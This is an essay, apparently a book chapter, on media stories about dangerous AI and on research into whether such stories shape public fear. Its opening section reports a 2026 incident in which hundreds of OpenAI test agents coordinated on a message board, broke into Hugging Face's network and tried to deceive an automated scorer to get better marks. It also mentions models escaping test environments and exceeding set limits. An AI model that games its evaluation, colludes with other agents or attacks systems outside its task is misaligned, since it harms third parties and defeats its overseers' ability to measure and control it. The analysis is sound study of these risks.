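On 16 July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal databases and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and that the company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

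The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July to test their skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, they discovered one another and set up a message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

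The agents' apparent motive was to get a better mark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues say this belief was wrong. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about how the scorer worked. They were less interested in stealing correct answers, since many already thought their tasks were impossible.

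Some of the agents' behaviour was organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others spoiled their own chances in the test to gather information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in during the main part of the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

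This evidence has limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals. They inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why a model acts. One reader on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and independence as those who investigate plane crashes.

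### How much of the old plot came true?

Parts of the incident would fit into a film. Like Colossus and Guardian, or the copies of Sable, the OpenAI agents found one another and cooperated without anyone planning it. They also showed a strong interest in tampering with the records of their actions, although in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

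Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity mainly to agents reaching the end of their runs and to a lack of useful results, so human intervention doesn't seem to have ended the attack either. Techzine reports that OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, there had been signs that could have led it to intervene earlier. Films prompt the question of why nobody pulls the plug, and in this case the people who could have done so hadn't understood what was happening.

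The differences are just as important. The agents did not discover a new kind of weapon. Their reported motive was to pass a test, not to harm or rule humanity, which makes them more like Bostrom's paperclip machine than Skynet as people usually remember it, though they did far less damage than either.

The incident is a fairly clear case of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill but the agents pursued the score. Facebook's bargaining programs had shown a similar mismatch in 2017, but the 2026 agents could do far more in the world, and they harmed a company outside the experiment.

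The attack also weakens the claim that Mythos was only a "proof of concept". Marcus was writing about one announcement in April, and OpenAI's models are different from Anthropic's, but three months later AI agents had penetrated the network of a real company that had working defences. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a "major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last. The post is persuasive about the warning, but it is much harder to know whether there will be others.

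### An enzyme and four years of work

A harmless discovery helps to distinguish fear of AI from the general habit of crediting machines with discoveries. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that the company's model had contributed to a finding about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and nobody presented the finding as a threat to humanity.

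The New York Times soon asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can help with a discovery after people have done most of the work. The dispute is about how much was left to discover when Claude became involved, and the two accounts don't settle that.

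As in the 2022 reports about poisons, the machine got the attention, and it was easy to miss the people whose earlier work made the discovery possible. This is only one example, but it suggests that stories about discoveries can leave people out even when nobody is frightened. A company that sells AI has a reason to credit its product with discoveries, whether they are useful or dangerous.

### Who did it, according to the headlines

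Friedman's column ran under headlines with different emphases. The San Juan Daily Star's *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026) kept the original emphasis on the company's decision to hold the model back. The Australian news site The Nightly wrote in its headline that Anthropic had "released" the model and that the model could be catastrophic. Headlines about the Hugging Face attack also differed. The French agency AFP made the agents the subject in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026), while Schneier's security blog entry, *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026), attributed the attack to OpenAI.

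| Event | Report | Who acts in the headline | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | The San Juan Daily Star | Anthropic, by holding back | That selected organisations had access |
| Mythos | Friedman, as printed in The Nightly | Anthropic, then the model | That the public could not use it |
| Hugging Face | Axios | One AI agent | That many agents took part, and who ran them |
| Hugging Face | AFP | Nearly 700 AI agents | That OpenAI was testing them |
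| Hugging Face | Schneier | OpenAI | That OpenAI did not order the attack |
| Enzymes | Reuters | Anthropic, then Claude | The Copenhagen group's work |

Axios can't fairly be blamed for leaving out OpenAI, since Hugging Face hadn't identified the agents' owner. A later report that describes only the agents as acting leaves out OpenAI's mistakes in setting up and monitoring the test, while one that describes only OpenAI as acting might lead a reader to think somebody there decided to attack a rival. "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face" is a little longer, but it describes both roles accurately.

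*The “Most Dangerous” AI Model*, an article from Talk to Robots, similarly objects that the phrase "most dangerous" in coverage of Mythos suggests agency and even intent. The main danger that Anthropic described with Mythos was misuse, while in the Hugging Face case the agents chose the target without instructions to do so. Headlines that focus on the machine therefore suit the Hugging Face case much better, though they need to mention the company as well.

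### Do companies profit from frightening people?

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to customers and investors. Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and blamed the press for repeating its claims uncritically. Newport quoted a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's, except that the product is "existential dread". In June, Newport criticised another Anthropic report, about AI that might design its own successor, as "a classic of the form". Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recommends this criticism and mentions his earlier joke that the Mythos launch deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing.

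The timing makes this charge somewhat more plausible. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. 18 days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who see such warnings as marketing, though it also describes Fable as extremely impressive. Anthropic had said all along that it would release such models when the safeguards were ready, but outsiders had little chance to judge what had changed in between.

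OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. GPT-2 turned out to be fine. The computer scientist David Bau thought the decision "felt like theater" and that OpenAI had given up nothing of importance. But Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, finds the case for restraint much clearer with Mythos, which was capable enough to break out of its test environment.

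The AI Security Institute's results are the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger. The institute doesn't sell Mythos, and it published the model's failures as well as its successes. Mozilla's repairs are also evidence, because its engineers would have had no reason to fix 271 flaws if they weren't real. Neither shows that Anthropic's motives were pure, but a warning can be both true and good for business. People who call the warning marketing often treat evidence about Anthropic's motives as evidence about the model.

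The warnings have not always been good for business, either. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with American export controls, and restored access on 1 July. The notice does not show that the company's own warnings led to the controls, but a firm that describes its product as a danger to national security has reason to expect that the government might treat it as one.

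OpenAI gained even less from Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its set limits in internal tests. If this was also publicity, it was an expensive kind, since a company can't sell a model it has shelved.

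Newport advises discounting almost everything AI companies claim until somebody independent has checked it. This is sensible if it also applies to people who dismiss the claims. Several sceptics accepted the Aisle experiment as quickly as Friedman accepted Anthropic's announcement. On 6 October, Anthropic widened access again, with a three-tier programme for security professionals that includes its newest Mythos model. The decision is as consistent with a long sales campaign as with the company's promise in April to release such models gradually, so it is poor evidence for either side.

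## Do these stories make people more afraid of AI?

The evidence that frightening stories about AI make the public more afraid of it is weaker than people tend to assume, whether they object to such stories or want more of them. In surveys, Americans who watch a lot of science fiction are not consistently more hostile to AI than those who watch little. In experiments, a short alarming article does make people more worried about AI, at least when researchers ask them immediately afterwards. But none of the experiments described here used a film, so they give only indirect evidence about *The Terminator* and its successors.

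### Four ways a story could change a mind

Communication researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each calls for different evidence. George Gerbner developed *cultivation* theory in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. It holds that long exposure to a medium slowly moves people's beliefs towards the world it depicts, so somebody who has watched thousands of murders on television may overestimate how many happen in real life. If the theory applies to AI, decades of hostile computers on screen would make heavy viewers more fearful than light viewers, even if no single film made much difference. To show this, researchers would have to follow people for years and rule out the possibility that fearful people choose more frightening films. The effect would probably be small. Erik Hermann and colleagues (2021) combined five decades of cultivation research and found an average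 correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and belief, so viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in what people believe.

*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which may lower people's resistance to its message. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had students read about a girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, and labelling it as fact or fiction made little difference. But people who already held those beliefs may have become absorbed more easily. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to read a more or less absorbing version of the same story, then check whether both absorption and beliefs differed between the groups.

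*Framing* means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out more than others. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes two common frames for AI. In the "social progress" frame, AI solves problems and improves lives. In the "Pandora's box" frame, AI gets out of control or causes a catastrophe, as in most machine-discovery stories. The effects of frames are fairly easy to test, because researchers can give different articles to randomly chosen people and compare their answers.

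*Priming* means bringing an idea to mind just before a question, which may change the answer. Researchers can test it by changing the order of the questions. A successful prime shows that an idea people already have can affect their survey answers, but not where they got the idea or whether the effect will last more than a few hours.

All four theories can make audiences sound more gullible than they are. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex* describes research in which people used films and novels to think about genetics but were well aware that the stories were fiction. People can presumably enjoy stories about Skynet in the same way, without expecting a real machine like it.

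### The "killer robots" experiment

One of the most direct experiments on science fiction and fear of machines is about weapons. Campaigners for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 paper in *International Studies Quarterly* and summarised their results on the website Good Authority.

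Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also varied the wording to see whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

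Neither the phrase nor the prime had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, support for a campaign to ban the weapons was also the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". She concluded that people fear killer robots because the machines are scary, whatever anyone calls them. Young and Carpenter also looked at the reasons people gave in their own words. Only a few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

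Unlike other viewers, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this a strong effect among fans. But they could not randomly assign people to be fans, so fans may oppose the weapons more because of some other trait that also draws them to science fiction. They did randomly assign who answered the film questions first, so the extra opposition among those fans is better evidence that thinking about films changed people's answers. However, it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are common.

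The lack of an effect on everyone else is also limited evidence that these films don't make people more afraid. The prime asked people about films without showing them one, and most Americans have come across the Terminator, so a reminder may have added little. The experiment mainly counts against the claim that campaigners raise fear just by mentioning a film. It is much weaker evidence against cultivation, which could have shaped people's views years before the survey.

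Giving autonomous weapons a frightening name changed hardly any minds, but other changes of wording did move opinion. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that support for the weapons rose when people read that the weapons were necessary.

### Do science fiction fans fear AI more?

Two surveys from the spring of 2020 asked Americans about AI in general. ChatGPT came out more than two years later, so few respondents had talked to a capable chatbot. Films may have been a larger source of their ideas about AI than they would be today.

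*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 people, of whom 228 (19%) thought that AI could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think this than anyone else. Those who thought the media depict AI realistically did seem more likely to think it, at about 24%, compared with 19% of those who thought the depictions unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this link as significant, but a gap of five points between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily arise by chance. Their test may also have counted people with no opinion about realism.

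Even if the gap is real, the causation could run in the other direction. Someone who already thinks AI could take over the world will naturally find a film about it realistic, even if no film has ever changed their mind. Among those with a view either way, 83% of the people who found AI on screen realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. The people who found it realistic may have had helpful robots such as R2-D2 in mind as well as threats such as Skynet.

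Nader and colleagues showed film clips to focus groups of students and university staff. After watching parts of *Terminator 2*, only one participant called such a doomsday realistic, and that person expected it to happen by accident, through a machine that was very smart in one way and "extremely stupid in another way". The participants had come to a university to discuss AI in return for pizza, so they were not typical viewers, and no comparison group watched something else.

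Brewer and colleagues came closer to separating cause from effect by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again about six months later. Each time, they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). This let them check whether what people watched in March predicted how their attitudes had changed by autumn.

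Science fiction viewing alone did not predict a significant change in support for AI, but following technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than people who rarely followed it. This fits the coverage at the time. Of the news stories that Brewer and colleagues examined, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box.

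Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits:

| People compared | Predicted support for AI, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Follow technology news regularly, never watch science fiction | 2.30 |
| Follow technology news regularly, watch science fiction regularly | 2.89 |
| Watch science fiction regularly, never talk about technology | 2.65 |
| Watch science fiction regularly, often talk about technology | 1.77 |

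Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the menacing films look exaggerated, while people who talked about films preferred the menacing ones because they made better conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. The gaps in the table look bigger than they are because they compare people at the extremes, and all the combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

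The survey measured support for AI, which is an imperfect measure of fear because someone can fear a technology and still want the government to study it. It also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Those who mentioned a danger were less supportive of AI than others. The 11% who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive, though many of them named menacing machines.

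Surveys since the release of ChatGPT have not strengthened the case that science fiction makes people afraid. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans for *Artists or art thieves* (2024) and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. In February 2024, communication researchers surveyed another 1,015 Americans and found that people who became more absorbed in science fiction were keener on making other planets habitable. People who like technology presumably like stories about it, so these correlations don't show that the stories caused the enthusiasm. But David Kirby, who studies how scientists advise film-makers, has argued that even a frightening film can create interest in what it depicts. His example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that helped to make people excited about virtual reality.

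Americans have nonetheless viewed AI science more negatively than science in general, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, and their opinion did not improve between 2024 and 2025 as more of them used the technology. This is consistent with the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but the paper does not determine whether the coverage caused the negative views. People may also have become wary from using AI or seeing its effect on their work.

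### What a page of text can do

Experiments with written messages avoid the problem of reverse causation because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of single sentences. Some people read that AI could make people safer and improve lives, and others read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the warning, 59% among those who read the positive sentence and 58% among those who read neither.

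Some of the people in this experiment also saw pictures of menacing machines from films. The pictures alone made no difference, but support was lowest among people who saw them with the alarming sentence. A still picture is a weak substitute for a whole film, so this result doesn't show that films have no effect.

Longer texts did more. In May 2024, three researchers at Georgia State University gave Americans one of two mock news articles, each a little over 400 words long. One promised improvements in health care, work, schools and public safety, and the other predicted harm in the same areas. A control group read only a definition of AI. The researchers analysed about 3,000 people's answers on seven-point scales, and found these differences from the control group:

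| Question | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for daily life? | 0.40 points more positive | 0.80 points more negative |
| Should the federal government regulate AI? | No significant change | 0.21 points more in favour |
| Can science overcome most problems? | No significant change | 0.22 points less confident |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | 0.31 points more in favour |

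The alarming article had about twice as much effect on people's expectations as the reassuring one. A shift of 0.8 on a seven-point scale is noticeable, though it would seldom turn an enthusiast into an opponent. The shift may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no matching way to remove careless readers from the control group. The alarming article was mostly about ordinary harms such as surveillance and lost skills, so the study tested a negative frame but not a machine-discovery story. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, German researchers also found that readers trusted AI more after a news-style article presenting it as progress than after one presenting it as a risk.

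Another experiment included stories about the use of AI to design chemical weapons, which is closer to the plot of a machine that discovers a poison. A student and her colleagues wrote them for an honours thesis, along with stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes and harmful chatbots. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after.

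Concern rose after both kinds of story, but significantly more after the stories about one victim. Readers also found those stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, even though it was set in the future and the others drew on news reports. The researchers could randomise who read which story but could not make the four dangers equally bad, so this story may have been more compelling simply because a nerve agent is more frightening than a deepfake.

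The comparison between one victim and many is stronger evidence than the general rise in concern. Every participant read about some danger, and answering questions about the dangers of AI twice in a few minutes could have caused part of the rise. The finding is also awkward for people who warn of extinction, because a story in which everyone dies has no obvious single victim. Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, for example, is mainly about an AI and what it does to humanity as a whole.

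For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested how the tone of a warning about AI catastrophe affects readers. She reports the results in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, three of which each read a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. One article was fearful, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

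The fearful article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. In the control group, 2% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9% of the fearful article's readers. The share of those readers who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which somewhat limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were too small to be significant. Roniger's analysis suggests that people are more willing to support regulation if they think it would work.

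Roniger asks readers to treat these results cautiously, because she tested many things without firm predictions. She also wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. Worrying people is also easier than getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction won't build the public movement its authors want. Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months, but she did not check whether they did.

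### A few minutes of reading and decades of films

These experiments measured opinion shortly after people had read something, so they don't show whether anyone was still worried a week later. The longest follow-up here is the six months between Brewer and colleagues' surveys, which examined people's ordinary viewing habits rather than the effect of any particular story. Six months is also a very short time to observe cultivation. By 2020, 52 years had passed since HAL first appeared in cinemas, so if such films had made people afraid of AI, much of the change would have happened before the first interview.

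A survey experiment can exaggerate the effect of a message. Participants have agreed to read it, see nothing else on the screen, and answer questions before talking to anyone who disagrees. Outside the experiment, many people would skip the message, and others would also read something optimistic about AI the same day.

But an experiment can also make stories look weaker than they are. If films had already convinced nearly everyone that intelligent machines might turn on their makers, a reminder of those films would change few answers. Fans might be no more afraid than other people, who would have picked up the same idea from jokes, headlines and pictures of metal skulls. Researchers would get much the same results if films had no influence at all. The experiments measure the effect of one more story on people who have already heard many, whereas the argument about Hollywood is mostly about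 the effect of all the earlier ones.

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has asked whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS, 2018). These experiments can't answer that question. To do so, researchers would need a comparison group who grew up without killer robots on screen but were otherwise like the rest of us. It would be more practical to pay randomly chosen people to watch several films about dangerous AI, pay others to watch something else, and question both groups for a year or more, though this would show only the effect of a few extra films.

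The environmental researcher Anthony Leiserowitz studied the 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* and found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't. But viewers may have been more worried to begin with. Only about a tenth of adults had seen the film, so it could not have changed national opinion much.

National surveys of average opinion may also miss some of these stories' influence. Nader and colleagues report that after New York's police acquired a robot dog in 2020, residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. Members of the City Council mentioned the resemblance when they objected to the robot. The police ended the contract in April 2021. The council members may have disliked the robot anyway and used the episode to support their case. But if the episode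 helped them win, it affected policy without making the average American any more afraid of AI.

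## Which AI dangers people picture, and which they overlook

Two people equally afraid of AI may fear different things, such as a robot army and a fake video of a politician. In interviews, people describe disastrous futures with AI more easily than good ones, and often borrow the details from films. But in polls, about half of Americans say they worry more about people using AI to do harm, while a third worry more about AI acting by itself.

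### Eight stories from before the chatbots

Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published an early survey on this subject, *"Scary Robots"*, in 2019. They presented a representative sample of British people with eight common stories about AI, in which each hope has a matching fear:

- AI helps people live much longer, or they become less human.
- It frees them from work, or it makes them useless.
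- It provides company and entertainment, or people lose interest in one another.
- It gives them power over their enemies, or it rises up against them.

Only two of the eight stories about AI in the survey, that it would help people live longer and that it would make their lives easier, made respondents more excited than concerned. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots.

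These answers date from before ChatGPT, so they are mostly of historical interest. The researchers chose the stories, so the survey can't show what people would have pictured unprompted. None of the eight stories is about a machine that discovers a dangerous technology, though machines in such stories often go on to rebel.

### What sixty students could imagine

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, and let them describe their own pictures of AI's future. Thirty of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying for a degree in science or engineering or working in IT, and only 15 liked science fiction.

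Vicsek and Pinter distinguish between imagination, the futures a person can describe, however unlikely, and expectation, what the person thinks will probably happen. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected. Separating the questions is useful because someone can describe a war against robots in detail without believing it will happen.

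The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a world in flames where people fought robots, then added that it was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One of them, asked to imagine a bad future, said, "Like the Matrix!" Vicsek and Pinter list uprisings, machine dictatorships, people no longer being needed, and alienation among the themes. These themes resemble three of the four fears in the British survey, and neither list includes a machine that discovers a weapon.

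The good futures were mostly vague or modest. Students hoped for better health care and more security, or imagined robots that wash the dishes. Very few mentioned a film, and the three titles Vicsek and Pinter recorded were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*. *Elysium* is an odd choice for a happy future, since its rich characters live in comfort on a space station while everyone else is stuck on a ruined Earth. Some students seem to have drawn on the pleasant part of a film, before the trouble starts.

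Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think it matters because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to argue for one, and will focus their political efforts on preventing harm.

The students expected much milder outcomes than the ones they imagined. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. One said the films all had "a little bit of truth in them" but were "terribly amplified". Students often placed the dramatic disasters 100 to 200 years away, which made them easy to ignore. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to how negative the films were.

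The films had also reached people who never watched them. Eight of the 60 said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up without prompting. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A third student knew about machine takeovers only from other people and from "funny jokes" on the internet. Her account is some evidence that a joke like the one about lasers can spread the idea to people who avoid the films, though it doesn't show that the jokes made her afraid.

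By the second set of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs and relied less on films. They talked much more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. Some thought fluent chatbots made science fiction look more plausible, while others thought using AI had shown that the films exaggerated.

The study's sixty students, all in one city, can't represent Hungary, let alone the worldwide audience for films like The Terminator, and Vicsek and Pinter don't claim that they do. The two sets of interviews were with different people, so they can't show whether anyone's views changed. Asking students to describe a very negative future with robots is also likely to prompt answers that resemble film plots.

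It is also unclear why people found good futures so hard to describe. Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of hopeful stories. But one of their students pointed out that a future where everyone is happy has less potential for drama, and it might be hard to describe no matter what films people had seen. Researchers could test this by giving some people detailed hopeful stories and seeing whether they then imagined more.

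### Stories that widen the view

An experiment on AI in health care did something similar with harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some participants read stories about possible harms, others also discussed them interactively, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms that people then named into 17 kinds and measured how varied the answers were with the formula

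H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fell into kind i. H is zero if everyone names the same kind of harm, and about 4.1 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17. It was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 among those who only read the stories and 3.7 among those who also discussed them. The control group's answers were therefore about as varied as an even spread over 5 kinds of harm, and the last group's were about as varied as an even spread over 13.

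The control group mostly thought of damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned political harms, cultural harms or violence that technology makes easier. Discussion may therefore explain much of the difference. The result still counts against the idea that stories necessarily narrow people's view of AI. Popular films may narrow it because so many of them have the same plot.

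### Does doom distract from present harms?

Many critics of doom stories argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's stories are wonderful and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make what they describe the greatest risk.

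The claim is plausible because attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for software that wrongly refuses people loans. Companies may also prefer to discuss machines that don't exist yet, because nobody can sue them over those machines. On this view, the people whom AI harms today are also hurt by the lack of interest in that harm.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present problems, and finds several of its steps weak. In one version, the warnings make AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from problems such as biased software. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, people would not necessarily have given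 less attention to biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same for every group.

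The researchers then asked whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the answers of people who had read the doom headlines differed from the control group's. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance, after allowing for the large number of comparisons.

| Question | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
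|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harms? (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked in this form | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause immediate harms? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked in this form | +0.12 (unclear) |
| How likely are immediate harms? (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| How significant would immediate harms be? (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

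The doom headlines made people more worried about existential harms, but they didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate ones. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample, the difference was small and in the other direction. The title of their paper is a little stronger than this result supports, since failing to find a consistent effect does not quite show that there is none. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness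 to present problems".

These questions also let participants rate every danger ten out of ten, but newspapers have limited space to cover dangers. A stricter test would show some participants the doom headlines, then ask everyone to divide a fixed sum of money between efforts to address present and future dangers.

The experiments barely test the claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple version of the distraction claim, but points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislator could care as much about biased software as before and still hold a hearing on extinction instead, because more journalists will come. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants over several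 years and estimate what would have happened without the doom stories, which would be much harder than showing people headlines.

Both sides of this dispute may also overlook people outside rich countries. According to the article that quotes the House of Lords, neither visions of doom nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers to the global South very well. It mentions Kenya, which had suffered from organised misinformation even before today's chatbots.

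### Does doom make anyone act?

Campaigners have a more practical reason to care about these stories, because they want to know which dangers will get people to sign a petition or write to a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message scores zero if people chose it as the most compelling about as often as the least.

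Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A deadly weapon therefore seems to have been more compelling than extinction in general, although the researchers suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the score of the weapons messages.

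The test has two weaknesses. It measured only which messages people preferred, so even the extinction messages might persuade many people to act, though fewer than the messages about jobs. And with only three messages on each subject, a single unpopular message can lower the average a lot. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the subject's average score was about zero.

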